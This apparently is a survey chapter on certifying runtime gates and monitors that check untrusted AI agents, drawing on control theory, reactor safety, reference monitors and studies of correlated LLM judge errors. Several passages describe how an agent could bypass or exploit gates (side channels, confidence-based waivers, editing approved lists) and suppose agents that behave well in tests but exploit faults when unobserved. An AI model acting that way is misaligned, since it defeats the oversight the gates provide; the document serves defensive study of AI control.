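Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on AI-written programs. They ran a much larger set of tests on programs that had passed a basic set, and those from weaker models failed more often. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the basic tests, the best number of tries was often under 10, even if computing was free. If the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use a weak model at all. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where human experts found more wrong answers among those that had passed the check when the problems had taken more attempts.

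### Certifying the whole set of admitted actions

To fix this, Wan and colleagues judge a gate by every action it would admit. At each step, the gate fixes a set of admissible actions, and the component can choose only from that set. An action is bad if it would break the specification or leave the system unable to use its fallback. The set is *setwise sound* if it contains no bad actions, and the *setwise risk* is the chance that it contains at least one. With ten valves that each have a 5 per cent chance of getting into the set, the setwise risk is 40 per cent.

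A low setwise risk is enough to guarantee a low risk of bad actions from any component. Let r be the setwise risk, the probability that the set contains a bad action. A component's proposals take effect only if they are in the set, so the probability that it carries out a bad action is at most r, however it chooses.

A low setwise risk is also necessary for such a bound. A component that can inspect both the set and the true state could submit a bad action whenever the set contains one, which happens with probability r. Therefore, no bound smaller than r can hold for all components.

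No real model has such perfect knowledge. If a company could show that its model would never search for weaknesses in the gate, it could accept a weaker bound. But its safety argument would then depend on the model again, and it would have to repeat the demonstration for each new version.

The gate doesn't have to list the set, because any fixed rule defines one. A rule that admits email only to addresses inside the company admits an unlimited number of messages, but none of them can send a customer record outside, as long as the addresses really are internal. A rule that blocks only exact copies of customer data always admits the email saying that the Leeds wholesaler owes roughly forty thousand pounds. Its setwise risk is therefore 1, even if it missed only 1 per cent of a sample of leaks when the company tested it. The theorem then gives the company no guarantee, though the rule may still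 stop most of the leaks that the company's agent would produce.

The proof shows that setwise soundness is necessary to guarantee that no bad action gets through the gate, but Wan and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary for safety itself. An action outside the certified range lacks a guarantee but may be harmless, and a system may meet its specification for reasons the certificate doesn't capture. A company with a setwise unsound gate might never let a bad action through, but it couldn't promise this for every model it might install.

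### The risk over a whole run

The gate usually can't observe the true state exactly, so it estimates a range of states that the system might be in. It should then admit only those actions that are good in every state within the range. For a run of n steps, Wan and colleagues bound the chance of a violation by

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ) + η.

- Γ is the estimation risk, the chance that the true state falls outside the estimated range at any point in the run.
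- Each ε is the admission risk at one step, the chance that the gate admits an action that is not good throughout the range.
- η is the residual risk of the design-time certificate, which states that good actions and timely use of the fallback will keep the system within its specification.

If none of these failures occurs, every action that takes effect is either good or a use of a fallback that still works, so the certificate applies and the specification holds. A violation therefore requires at least one of the failures, so its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the failures are not independent.

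The certificate is design-time assurance, but it covers the system and its fallback and requires no assumptions about the component. The component affects only how well the system performs. A poor component repeatedly outputs actions outside the set, so the system spends much of its time in the fallback.

The middle term can make the bound useless. If the admission risk is one in a million at each step, the risks add up to 1 over a million steps, and the bound only limits the chance of a violation to at most 100 per cent. Adding the risks can overstate the total, but if the errors are independent and the component exploits each one, the chance of at least one bad action in a million steps is still about 63 per cent. An agent that acts once a second takes that many steps in less than 12 days.

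A deterministic admission rule can remove the ε term from the bound. If the gate correctly calculates which actions are good throughout the range, without random sampling or statistical tests, then every ε is zero and the bound shrinks to Γ + η. Someone has to establish that the calculation is correct, but only once, when building the gate. Determinism alone isn't enough, because a flawed deterministic rule has the same flaw at every step. For example, an AI checker could always return the same verdict on the same email and still be wrong about some emails.

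The remaining uncertainty is in the estimate of the state. Wan and colleagues warn that 13 measurements, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval, don't give 95 per cent confidence in the state as a whole. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is only 51 per cent. The estimate also has to be reliable whatever the component does, which is easier to show if the errors come from an outside source, such as noise in a gauge. Calibrating the estimate on records of one controller doesn't by itself show that it will be as reliable with another.

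Ray (2026) looked at the same problem for AI checkers that judge a language-model agent's actions in *What Can Be Enforced?*. One way to limit the risk over a run of H steps to δ is to allow a miss rate of δ/H at each step. Limiting the risk to 1 per cent over 100 steps would then require a miss rate of one in 10,000 per step. Calibrating on complete runs avoids dividing by H, but it requires enough runs that are statistically comparable with those the agent will have in use.

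Ray tried to certify 23 AI judges, using 97 harmless instructions and 35 harmful ones. With so few harmful examples, the only rule Ray could certify for any judge at a miss rate of at most 5 per cent on a single decision was to block everything. When Ray relaxed the target to 10 per cent, one of the better judges missed about 1 per cent of the harmful instructions but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless ones. A larger sample would help, but the certificate would still depend on harmful actions in use resembling those in the sample.

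### No way around the gate

The bound also assumes that the component can act only through the gate. If a proposed action is in the admitted set, it takes effect; otherwise, the system uses the fallback. If the component bypasses the gate with probability p, the probability that a bad action takes effect is at least p times the probability that the component acts badly when it bypasses the gate. The theory can't limit that conditional probability, because it assumes nothing about the component.

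The finance agent's other means of acting might include a shared calendar that outsiders can read, or a program that the agent writes and someone else later runs. To establish the no-bypass condition, the company has to go through every permission the agent has, because testing the gate can't establish it.

A less obvious bypass can be built into the gate's own rules. Suppose the company finds that its agent is nearly always right when it reports high confidence, and saves time by waiving the check in those cases. A component that always reported the highest confidence, whether through malice or because retraining had made it overconfident, would then never be checked. Wan and colleagues show that with such a waiver, no setwise risk below 1 can hold for all components. The waiver might work well for years with the model the company tested it on, then fail with the next one.

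The gate can still use the component's output, provided the set of admitted items stays sound whatever that output is. For example, if the component produces a shortlist and the gate admits only the listed items that it would have certified anyway, the shortlist can only make the set smaller.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies this to customer-service agents. Its gate takes facts from the company's own database and a log of earlier events, and treats everything in the agent's request as untrusted. For example, if a customer must approve an exchange before the agent makes it, the customer confirms on a separate trusted screen, and the approval works only once, for that exact exchange. An agent's claim that "the customer has already agreed" has no effect, whether the agent is lying, mistaken or repeating text that an outsider has planted.

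The source of the gate's facts also needs protection. If the finance agent could edit the list of approved recipients, it could widen what the gate admits without changing the gate itself. *Agenra* (2026), another gate of this type, forbids the agent to change the policy or issue approvals, and is designed to block violations even when the agent deliberately proposes them. But if an attacker has altered the address directory that Agenra consults, the gate can follow its rule correctly and still approve the wrong address.

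### What the gate cannot observe

Suppose a customer's outside accountant asks for the customer's balance. Sending it is harmless if the customer has authorised the accountant and a leak otherwise. The email is the same either way, so the gate has to rely on other signs, such as a note in the customer's file that staff sometimes forget to add or remove.

Wan and colleagues prove that for any two situations like these, where an action is good in one and bad in the other,

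miss risk + refusal rate + distinguishability ≥ 1.

The miss risk is the setwise risk in the situation where the action is bad. The refusal rate is how often the gate refuses the action in the situation where the action is harmless. Distinguishability measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the gate's observations differ between the two situations. It is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any event the gate could observe, called the total-variation distance.

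Suppose the company allows a miss risk of 0.01 and the distinguishability is 0.10. If the accountant has no authority, the gate may admit the email at most 1 per cent of the time. Whether the gate admits the email depends on what it observes, so the probability of admission can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two situations. If the accountant has authority, the gate can therefore admit the email at most 11 per cent of the time, and must refuse a proper request at least 89 per cent of the time. A cleverer decision rule can't improve on this, because the proof uses only the information that reaches the gate.

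More observations help only if they bear on the difference between the two situations. For gauges with ordinary random noise, Wan and colleagues' upper limit on distinguishability grows with the square root of the number of readings, so four times as many readings can at most double it. If the two situations look identical to every available instrument, no number of readings will separate them. For example, if a customer gives permission by telephone and nobody writes it down, a gate that searches the files more thoroughly still won't find a record of it.

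An experiment by Ray shows that a checker can fail because it lacks information or because it doesn't use the information it has. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which an agent proposed exactly the same action on the same instruction. The instruction came from the user in one case, and from a document or another outside source in the other, unauthorised case. A checker that read only the action could do no better than chance. When three AI judges were also given the source, the largest rated the unauthorised case as more suspicious in 97 per cent of the pairs, a smaller one did so in 56 per cent, and the smallest stayed at 50 per cent. Supplying the source raised the limit on what a checker could do, but only the largest judge came close to that limit.

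The system can still operate safely under uncertainty despite this limit. The company could prevent the doubt in advance by giving the agent access only to customers whose accountants have written authority. Or the gate could admit only actions that are harmless either way, such as an email telling the accountant to ask the customer for the balance. Failing that, the system can fall back on passing the request to a person. But when the evidence is too weak, the gate can't reliably determine whether the accountant has authority without refusing many good requests.

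*Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gate may be unable to certify an action even if it can perfectly tell two particular states apart. Suppose a bridge has a weight limit and a sensor that weighs only the front axle of each lorry. The sensor can easily distinguish an empty lorry from one with a heavy load on both axles, but it can't establish that any lorry is under the limit, because the weight on the rear axle could be anything.

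The theorem matters for the choice of sensors. In the paper's two-sensor example, the best plan for telling two states apart takes every reading from one sensor, but the gate then cannot certify any action subject to the limit, however many readings it takes. The best plan for certifying actions takes about 63 per cent of the readings from the first sensor and 37 per cent from the second. A test of how well a gate separates known good cases from known bad ones may therefore give little information about which actions it can safely admit.

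### The Boeing 777 near Perth

Rushby used the Boeing 777 incident of August 2005 to illustrate an assumption that no monitor could feasibly have checked. The official investigation supports the general point that a system can't always detect its own faults, but it complicates the example.

*In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2007) describes an aircraft that was climbing through about 38,000 feet on its way to Kuala Lumpur when its display showed it was close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, but the automatic throttle was still armed and added thrust. The crew returned to Perth and landed safely.

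The false readings came from a unit with six accelerometers, which measure changes in motion. The unit's software acted as a kind of gate for data by identifying faulty sensors and excluding them. One accelerometer failed in June 2001, and the software correctly stopped using it, but lost track of the exclusion each time the power went off and on again. This did no harm until another accelerometer failed, about a second before the upset. The software excluded that one and let the first back in, although the first was still producing large false values.

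Rushby describes a restart with two faulty accelerometers. According to the investigators, only one was faulty at the restart, and the aircraft's maintenance computer had recorded its failure. The start-up software did not read that record, so the checker lacked information that was already on board. Reading the record at start-up would have been an ordinary design change, and the manufacturer later corrected the software.

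Other failures are much harder to observe. Most broken accelerometers of this type output zero, which is also what a working one outputs in steady flight. A gate that read only that sensor could not distinguish the two. The usual solution is a second, independent source, and the aircraft had one. Its main flight computer compared the unit's values with those from a backup unit, which made the upset less severe. Earlier analysis had concluded that such false outputs could not occur and that the comparison was unnecessary, but the manufacturer had kept it.

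A monitor that cannot check an assumption directly may still be able to estimate how likely it is to hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. A design-time proof shows that the vehicle keeps its distance from obstacles, assuming its detector's error stays below a certain size. The vehicle has only sonar readings, not the true distance, so no monitor can confirm this assumption outright. Ruchkin and colleagues would instead calculate a confidence level for each assumption and combine the levels according to which assumptions matter at that moment. An assumption about missed obstacles, for instance, no longer matters once the vehicle has detected one. If the confidence levels are accurate, the result is a lower bound on the chance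 that the mission is safe, but their accuracy depends on knowing how the sensors err.

A monitor can also look for signs that the certificate no longer fits the system. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, study certificates that assign each state a danger score, which should never rise on average while the certificate is valid. Their monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the score will rise. It raises an alarm if the total reaches 20 units. If the certificate is valid, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 5 per cent, however often someone checks the total.

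This limits false alarms but not misses. A wrong certificate may cause harm before enough evidence has built up to trigger an alarm, and a run without an alarm doesn't establish that η is small. In tests on a robot controlled by a large AI model, intervening after each alarm reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the monitoring took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

### How far a language-model agent fits

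Sankar and colleagues came close to testing the idea directly by putting the same type of gate in front of five language models of very different sizes. They wrote the rules for retail, airline and telecom customer service in the proof assistant Lean, and proved that the program making the decisions follows the rules' formal meaning. The gate is deterministic and blocks an action if any fact it needs is missing. The models carried out at least 33 actions that the rules forbid without the gate, and none with it.

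The share of tasks they completed, in per cent, still depended heavily on the model:

| Model size (parameters) | No gate | Gate that only refuses | Gate that also explains the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 48.9 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| 2 billion | 68.3 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| 4 billion | 83.8 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| 9 billion | 84.9 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| 27 billion | 77.7 | 75.9 | 71.2 |

Wan and colleagues predict this division, in which safety depends on the gate and usefulness depends on the component. The figures come from one run of each task, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. As long as the gate has accurate facts and every action that matters passes through it, the absence of forbidden actions follows from the proof and doesn't depend on the sample in the same way.

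The guarantee covers only the written rules, and writing them is the hardest part of the model to apply to language. A control engineer can often calculate which actions are acceptable from the physics of the plant. Sankar and colleagues had to translate policies written for people, and could formalise only the parts that a gate on the agent's actions can enforce. An AI judge that read the original policies found a breach in 9.7 per cent of runs without the gate and in 5.6 per cent with it. The judge makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that a good deal of the policy lay outside the formal rules. *Agenra* likewise points out that the gate can't enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy.

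When a check has gaps of this kind, the component's behaviour matters again. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, put two open models behind the same deterministic gate, which let harmful actions through in 1.3 per cent of attacked runs with one model and 7.7 per cent with the other. The gate determines which harmful actions can pass, but their frequency depends on how often the model attempts them. A company that measured the lower figure couldn't assume it would still apply after changing models.

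When agents can run arbitrary commands on a computer, the gate also has to work out what each command will do. *Tether* (2026) infers this from the requests programs make to the operating system. In tests on two sets of programming tasks, it caught every violation, with false alarms in 2.3 to 5.0 per cent of cases, but these results cover only runs whose actions it could model. If a gate refuses whatever it can't model, the admitted set stays sound, but the agent may become much less useful. In a second set of tests, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission only to read data, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

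*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from standard cryptographic assumptions that outside filters can't in general screen a language model's harmful inputs and outputs, so judgement has to be part of the model. This is a serious objection to filters that try to recognise harmful content. It has less force against a gate that admits only what it can certify, because such a gate can refuse a message without knowing whether it is harmful. However, the gate might have to refuse almost all open-ended writing.

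An agent also reacts to being blocked, so records of how it behaves without a gate don't show how it will behave with one. Ray reran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate based on an AI judge. With one judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With another judge the figures were 29 and 22, too close to show that the gate helped. A setwise sound gate would keep its guarantee through such changes in behaviour, but a gate that relies on measured error rates has to be retested with the agent responding to its refusals.

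The theory assumes a single gate, but the finance agent may need separate gates for email, payments and the customer database. Schneider's gates combine easily, but Wan and colleagues warn that the accounting for risk is harder to extend to several gates with different, incomplete information. What one gate can infer may depend on another gate's decisions, which it can't observe. Routing every action through one gate with access to all the information avoids this problem, but that gate will be larger and harder to verify.

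The bound also assumes a certified fallback, as in Sha's Simplex architecture. Holding back an email is usually safe, but stopping an agent that has updated half of a set of linked accounts may not be. In this theory, an action is good only if a safe fallback remains available after it.

If the company changed models, it would therefore need new safety evidence for only some parts of its gate. A rule that limits email to approved addresses would need none, provided that the new model had no additional permissions and could not edit the list. The company would still want to test whether the new model did its job. It would also have to remeasure the miss rate of the filter that looks for customer details in messages, because the old rate was measured on emails the old model wrote. The new measurement would have to account for the model trying again after each refusal.

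## How far the checker itself must be trusted

A company that uses a runtime checker must show that the checker is reliable, but no longer has to show that the agent is. The checker's error rate must hold for whatever the agent submits. If the checker is a small program, engineers can try to prove this, which moves the proof from the agent to the checker. If the checker is another language model, they can only measure its errors, and they also have to find out whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

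### The reference monitor

Computer security had to deal with untrusted components long before AI did. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a program to take control of it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building the system around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

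- **It must be tamper-proof.** If a user's program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worthless.
- **It must always be invoked.** If some programs are exempt from the checks, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- **It must be small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

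The second requirement is the no-bypass condition, and the third brings back design-time proof. Anderson wanted a proof that a formal model of the mechanism was secure, then a demonstration that the real machine matched the model. Anderson did not accept hiring experts to try to break in as a substitute, because if such a "tiger team" failed, the owner would still not know whether the system was secure. The panel also knew of no team that had ever failed.

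GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but whenever a program needed to read or print something, the operating system did so on its behalf, mostly with that check suspended. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the checker, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

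The finance company's gate could have similar faults. If the gate relies on a large mail program to unpack attachments, that program is part of the gate, and so is any tool that can edit the list of approved addresses. Anderson extended the requirement to the compiler that builds the checker. Someone must either certify that the compiler has no hidden entrances or examine its output. A company that has its agent write and maintain the gate's code faces the same problem.

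De Niz (2020), in *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, applies these requirements to a drone. A small verified program, the enforcer, monitors an unverified controller and replaces its unsafe commands. De Niz counts the enforcer as trusted only if it is verified and protected, because a faulty or compromised controller could otherwise overwrite the enforcer's memory. Even with its memory protected, the enforcer might issue the right command too late to prevent a crash. De Niz therefore proposes running the enforcer in a verified layer beneath the operating system, with a timer that the controller can't disturb.

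### Two ways to shut down a reactor

Even a careful proof leaves some doubt, because it may rest on a wrong assumption. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) express that doubt as a probability and show how to combine it with the failure rate of a less trustworthy component.

The work grew out of the difficulty of assessing Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so it was required to fail on at most one *demand* (an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down) in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and uses no software, so its makers might reasonably have claimed that it had no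 design faults.

It is tempting to multiply the two systems' failure rates. If each failed on one demand in 1,000, both would then fail on one in a million. This is wrong in general because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that each of two systems fails on 1 per cent of demands, and that all the failures occur among the hardest tenth, where each system fails 10 per cent of the time. Even if the failures are otherwise unrelated, both systems fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 1,000. Multiplying the overall rates gives one in 10,000. The correct formula is

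P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two systems find the same demands difficult. Engineers rarely know its value.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking whether the simpler system, B, has any faults at all, instead of how often it fails. They call B *perfect* if it would never fail critically, however long it was in use. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

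1. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if both systems fail. A perfect B never fails, so this requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fact about B as a whole and doesn't change from one demand to the next. If pA and pB are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand.
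4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the chance that the whole system fails on a demand is at most pA × pB.

B either has a fault or doesn't, but we can still give its imperfection a probability, pB. *Modelling the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains this by comparing building B to drawing one program from an urn that contains every program comparable teams might have written for this job using the same methods. pB is the chance of drawing a faulty one.

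The probability that a gate is imperfect doesn't grow with use, unlike the cumulative risk from a per-action miss rate. If there is a 99 per cent chance that a gate is perfect, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that it never misses anything, however many actions it checks. A proof of the gate is therefore worth much more than a good test result.

### When doubts about A and B are linked

The argument takes pA and pB as known, but assessors have to estimate them, and a single piece of evidence can affect both estimates. If A fails during testing, an assessor may wonder whether the developers understood what the reactor needed. That would be a reason to doubt B as well.

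Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, pA is one in 10,000 and pB is one in 1,000. If they didn't, pA is one in 100 and pB is one in 10. Averaging each probability and then multiplying gives a system failure rate of about one in 3,900. The correct calculation multiplies within each case before averaging and gives one in 2,000, almost twice as high.

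Littlewood and Rushby reply that such links must come from something the two systems share, such as a misunderstood requirement or a common sensor. They set aside a probability C for faults of this kind and assume that, if one exists, A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB,

where pA and pB now apply only when there is no shared fault. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the remaining doubts are independent because the evidence for A and the evidence for B are so different. Random testing can support a value of pA down to about one in 10,000. The case for B depends on analysis and proof, which cover easy and hard demands alike. If tests or analysis ever reveal a fault in B during this assessment, the claim of perfection is finished and the engineers have to replace B entirely.

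For a well-made system, Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for pA and one in 100 for pB. The bound is then about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from C, so improving the two systems can at most halve it. If pA and pB were each one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000. Britain's guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends claiming no less than one in 100,000 for shared faults, so an assessor following it can't simply choose a smaller C to make the result look better.

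This method is sound, but it relies on a number that nobody can measure directly. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that, when they wrote, nobody had experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection either. They also describe an alternative by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo that does not assume independence and lets assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that pB is too, can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure rate is below one in 100 million. If the remaining 15 per cent doubt proves justified, the calculation puts no such limit on the failure rate.

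Testing can't easily establish that a program is perfect, because a program with a tiny failure rate would pass the same tests. Zhao and colleagues report that, on the most cautious assumptions, even an endless series of successful tests need not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore suggest a weaker claim, *quasi-perfection*, which means having a failure rate below some very small number ε. The bound then becomes

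ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB,

with pB now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. A reactor might make two demands a year for 50 years. With ε at one in 10,000, a quasi-perfect system has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through all 100 demands without failing. To have the same chance over a million actions, an AI agent's gate would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million. Tests alone could hardly establish that, so a gate on a busy agent depends more heavily on proof.

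### If the component fails on purpose

Littlewood and Rushby were concerned with accidental faults. Applying their formula to a component that might misbehave deliberately requires a short inference.

The probability pA describes failures on demands in ordinary operation. An agent trying to leak records, or following an outsider's instructions to do so, could attempt a leak on every demand. That would raise pA to 1, and the bound would become pB plus the small allowance for shared faults. In the example above, the bound would rise from two in 100,000 to about one in 100, or 500 times higher.

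A low measured value of pA doesn't solve this problem. The third step of the argument requires A's failures to be independent of B's imperfection. If the agent can discover the gate's faults and misbehaves only when it can exploit one, the two are closely linked, and the probabilities can no longer be multiplied. The agent could behave impeccably in every test with a sound gate and still leak records through a faulty one. The probability of a leak is still at most pB, because a leak still requires an imperfect gate. The second step's assumption that a faulty B fails whenever A does was very pessimistic for a reactor, but it is much more realistic for an agent that looks for the fault.

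Evidence about the agent's past behaviour therefore adds nothing to a guarantee that has to cover hostile agents. Wan and colleagues likewise conclude that such a guarantee has to come from the gate. Littlewood and Rushby think values of pB between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel. A company that needed a risk of one in 100,000 for a reactor could reach it by combining such a channel with a fairly reliable second channel. With an agent that might be hostile, the gate would have to provide all of the assurance, and the pB needed for the same risk is outside the credible range.

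### Verified monitors and the cost of proof

Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitors that are either formally verified or generated automatically from a formal specification. Automatic generation avoids some human mistakes, but the tools can have faults too. In 2019 Joshua Schneider, David Basin and two colleagues wrote VeriMon, a monitor for rules about data and time, such as "every large payment must have had an approval within the previous week". They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that its verdicts are correct. When they compared VeriMon with two established but unverified monitors, the outputs sometimes differed. Faults that make a monitor miss violations are hard to notice in service, because its output is the same as when there are none.

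Engineers rarely went this far because proofs took so much work. The standard example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C code required 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this because a model's mistakes in writing proofs do little damage. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

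Strong evidence for this prediction appeared within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern the compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed, including one in the XML-reading library libexpat that could make a program write past the end of its memory buffer.

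The libraries already had test programs that fed them random data to check for crashes. The researchers converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input could cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 entry points and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and that they depend on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux being accurate.

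A similar proof would help the finance company, since a gate that crashes on an unusual attachment might let the message through or stop all email. But a gate can run without crashing and still approve the wrong messages. To rule that out, the company would need a specification of which messages the gate should approve, which it can't get by converting a crash test. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes this point about AI-written proofs generally. It describes an engineer at Anthropic who had a model formalise Anthropic's toolkit for building agents and obtained 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to choosing the specification and the model of the world. They write on the blog of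 a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that expertise is still necessary, but earlier cases support their claim.

One of those cases is American Airlines Flight 903, which Littlewood and Rushby discuss. In May 1997 the aircraft, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor that checked for failure of one of the aircraft's data connections treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its specification required, so proving that its code met the specification wouldn't have prevented the problem.

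Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong standard for the link between a monitored sign and the event it is meant to indicate. For example, a fast roll is good evidence of faulty data in normal flight but poor evidence in a stall. Because a sign's reliability varies from one occasion to the next, engineers have to estimate it.

Flight 903 also shows why false alarms need separate treatment. A failure is missed only if the monitored system fails and the monitor is imperfect, so the two probabilities multiply. The monitor can cause a false alarm by itself. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a one-in-1,000 probability of imperfection in the monitor would be enough to reduce missed failures substantially. When a false alarm is dangerous, the probability of an imperfection that causes false alarms might have to be as low as one in a million, although tests showing that the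 monitor rarely raises them could relax this requirement.

Fear of false alarms can also lead designers to weaken a checker. The Airbus A340 on which two engines flamed out over Europe in 2005 had low-fuel detectors in its tanks that served as an independent check on its two main fuel computers. The aircraft's warning computer ignored the detectors' alarm unless both main computers had already been declared faulty, probably because the main computers could normally judge the fuel more accurately.

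Despite these problems, aircraft guidelines allow a version of the trade. A system that needs the highest level of assurance can combine an operating part built to a level two steps lower with a monitor built to the highest level. Engineers can then do less work on the larger operating part and concentrate on the monitor, which is small enough to verify.

### When the checker is a language model

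A rule about approved addresses is simple enough to verify. Recognising that an email describes a customer without naming one usually takes a language model, and nobody can plausibly claim that such a model never errs. pB is therefore 1, and Littlewood and Rushby's bound becomes pA, which the checker does nothing to lower. The company has to go back to using the two failure rates and the covariance between them.

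Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. They had students at two universities separately write 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence task, then ran a million test cases on each program. The programs were individually very good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the tests at least two programs failed together, far more than independent failures would produce. This happened because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong, not because the students had copied one another. Littlewood and Rushby note that using several versions still brought considerable benefits on average, although we can't tell from the average how much any particular pair will help.

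Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten answer choices per question, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

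Buying the checker from a different company gives only limited protection against shared errors. After allowing for the models' accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their developers and designs differed. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this pattern, because two good models that both gave the right answer would then be counted as making the same error. Such mistakes seem unlikely to explain all of it, since almost every pair agreed more often than chance would predict.

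These rates matter when one model checks another's answers. Suppose the checker works out its own answer and approves the agent's answer if the two match. If only the agent is wrong, the checker catches the error. If both are wrong, the error passes when they chose the same wrong answer, which would happen about 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard. Kim and colleagues simulated this arrangement and found that every checker overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. The checkers also underestimated stronger models, because a checker that has the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake.

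Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so an overlap of 82 per cent means nothing. The basic measure is

(observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap).

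If the observed overlap were 91 per cent, the score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. Goel and colleagues refine the score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by factoring in the probability each model gives to each answer.

They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 per cent right against 41 per cent. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so progress in AI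 may not solve this problem by itself.

Those models are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, a benchmark from October 2026, has similar results. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

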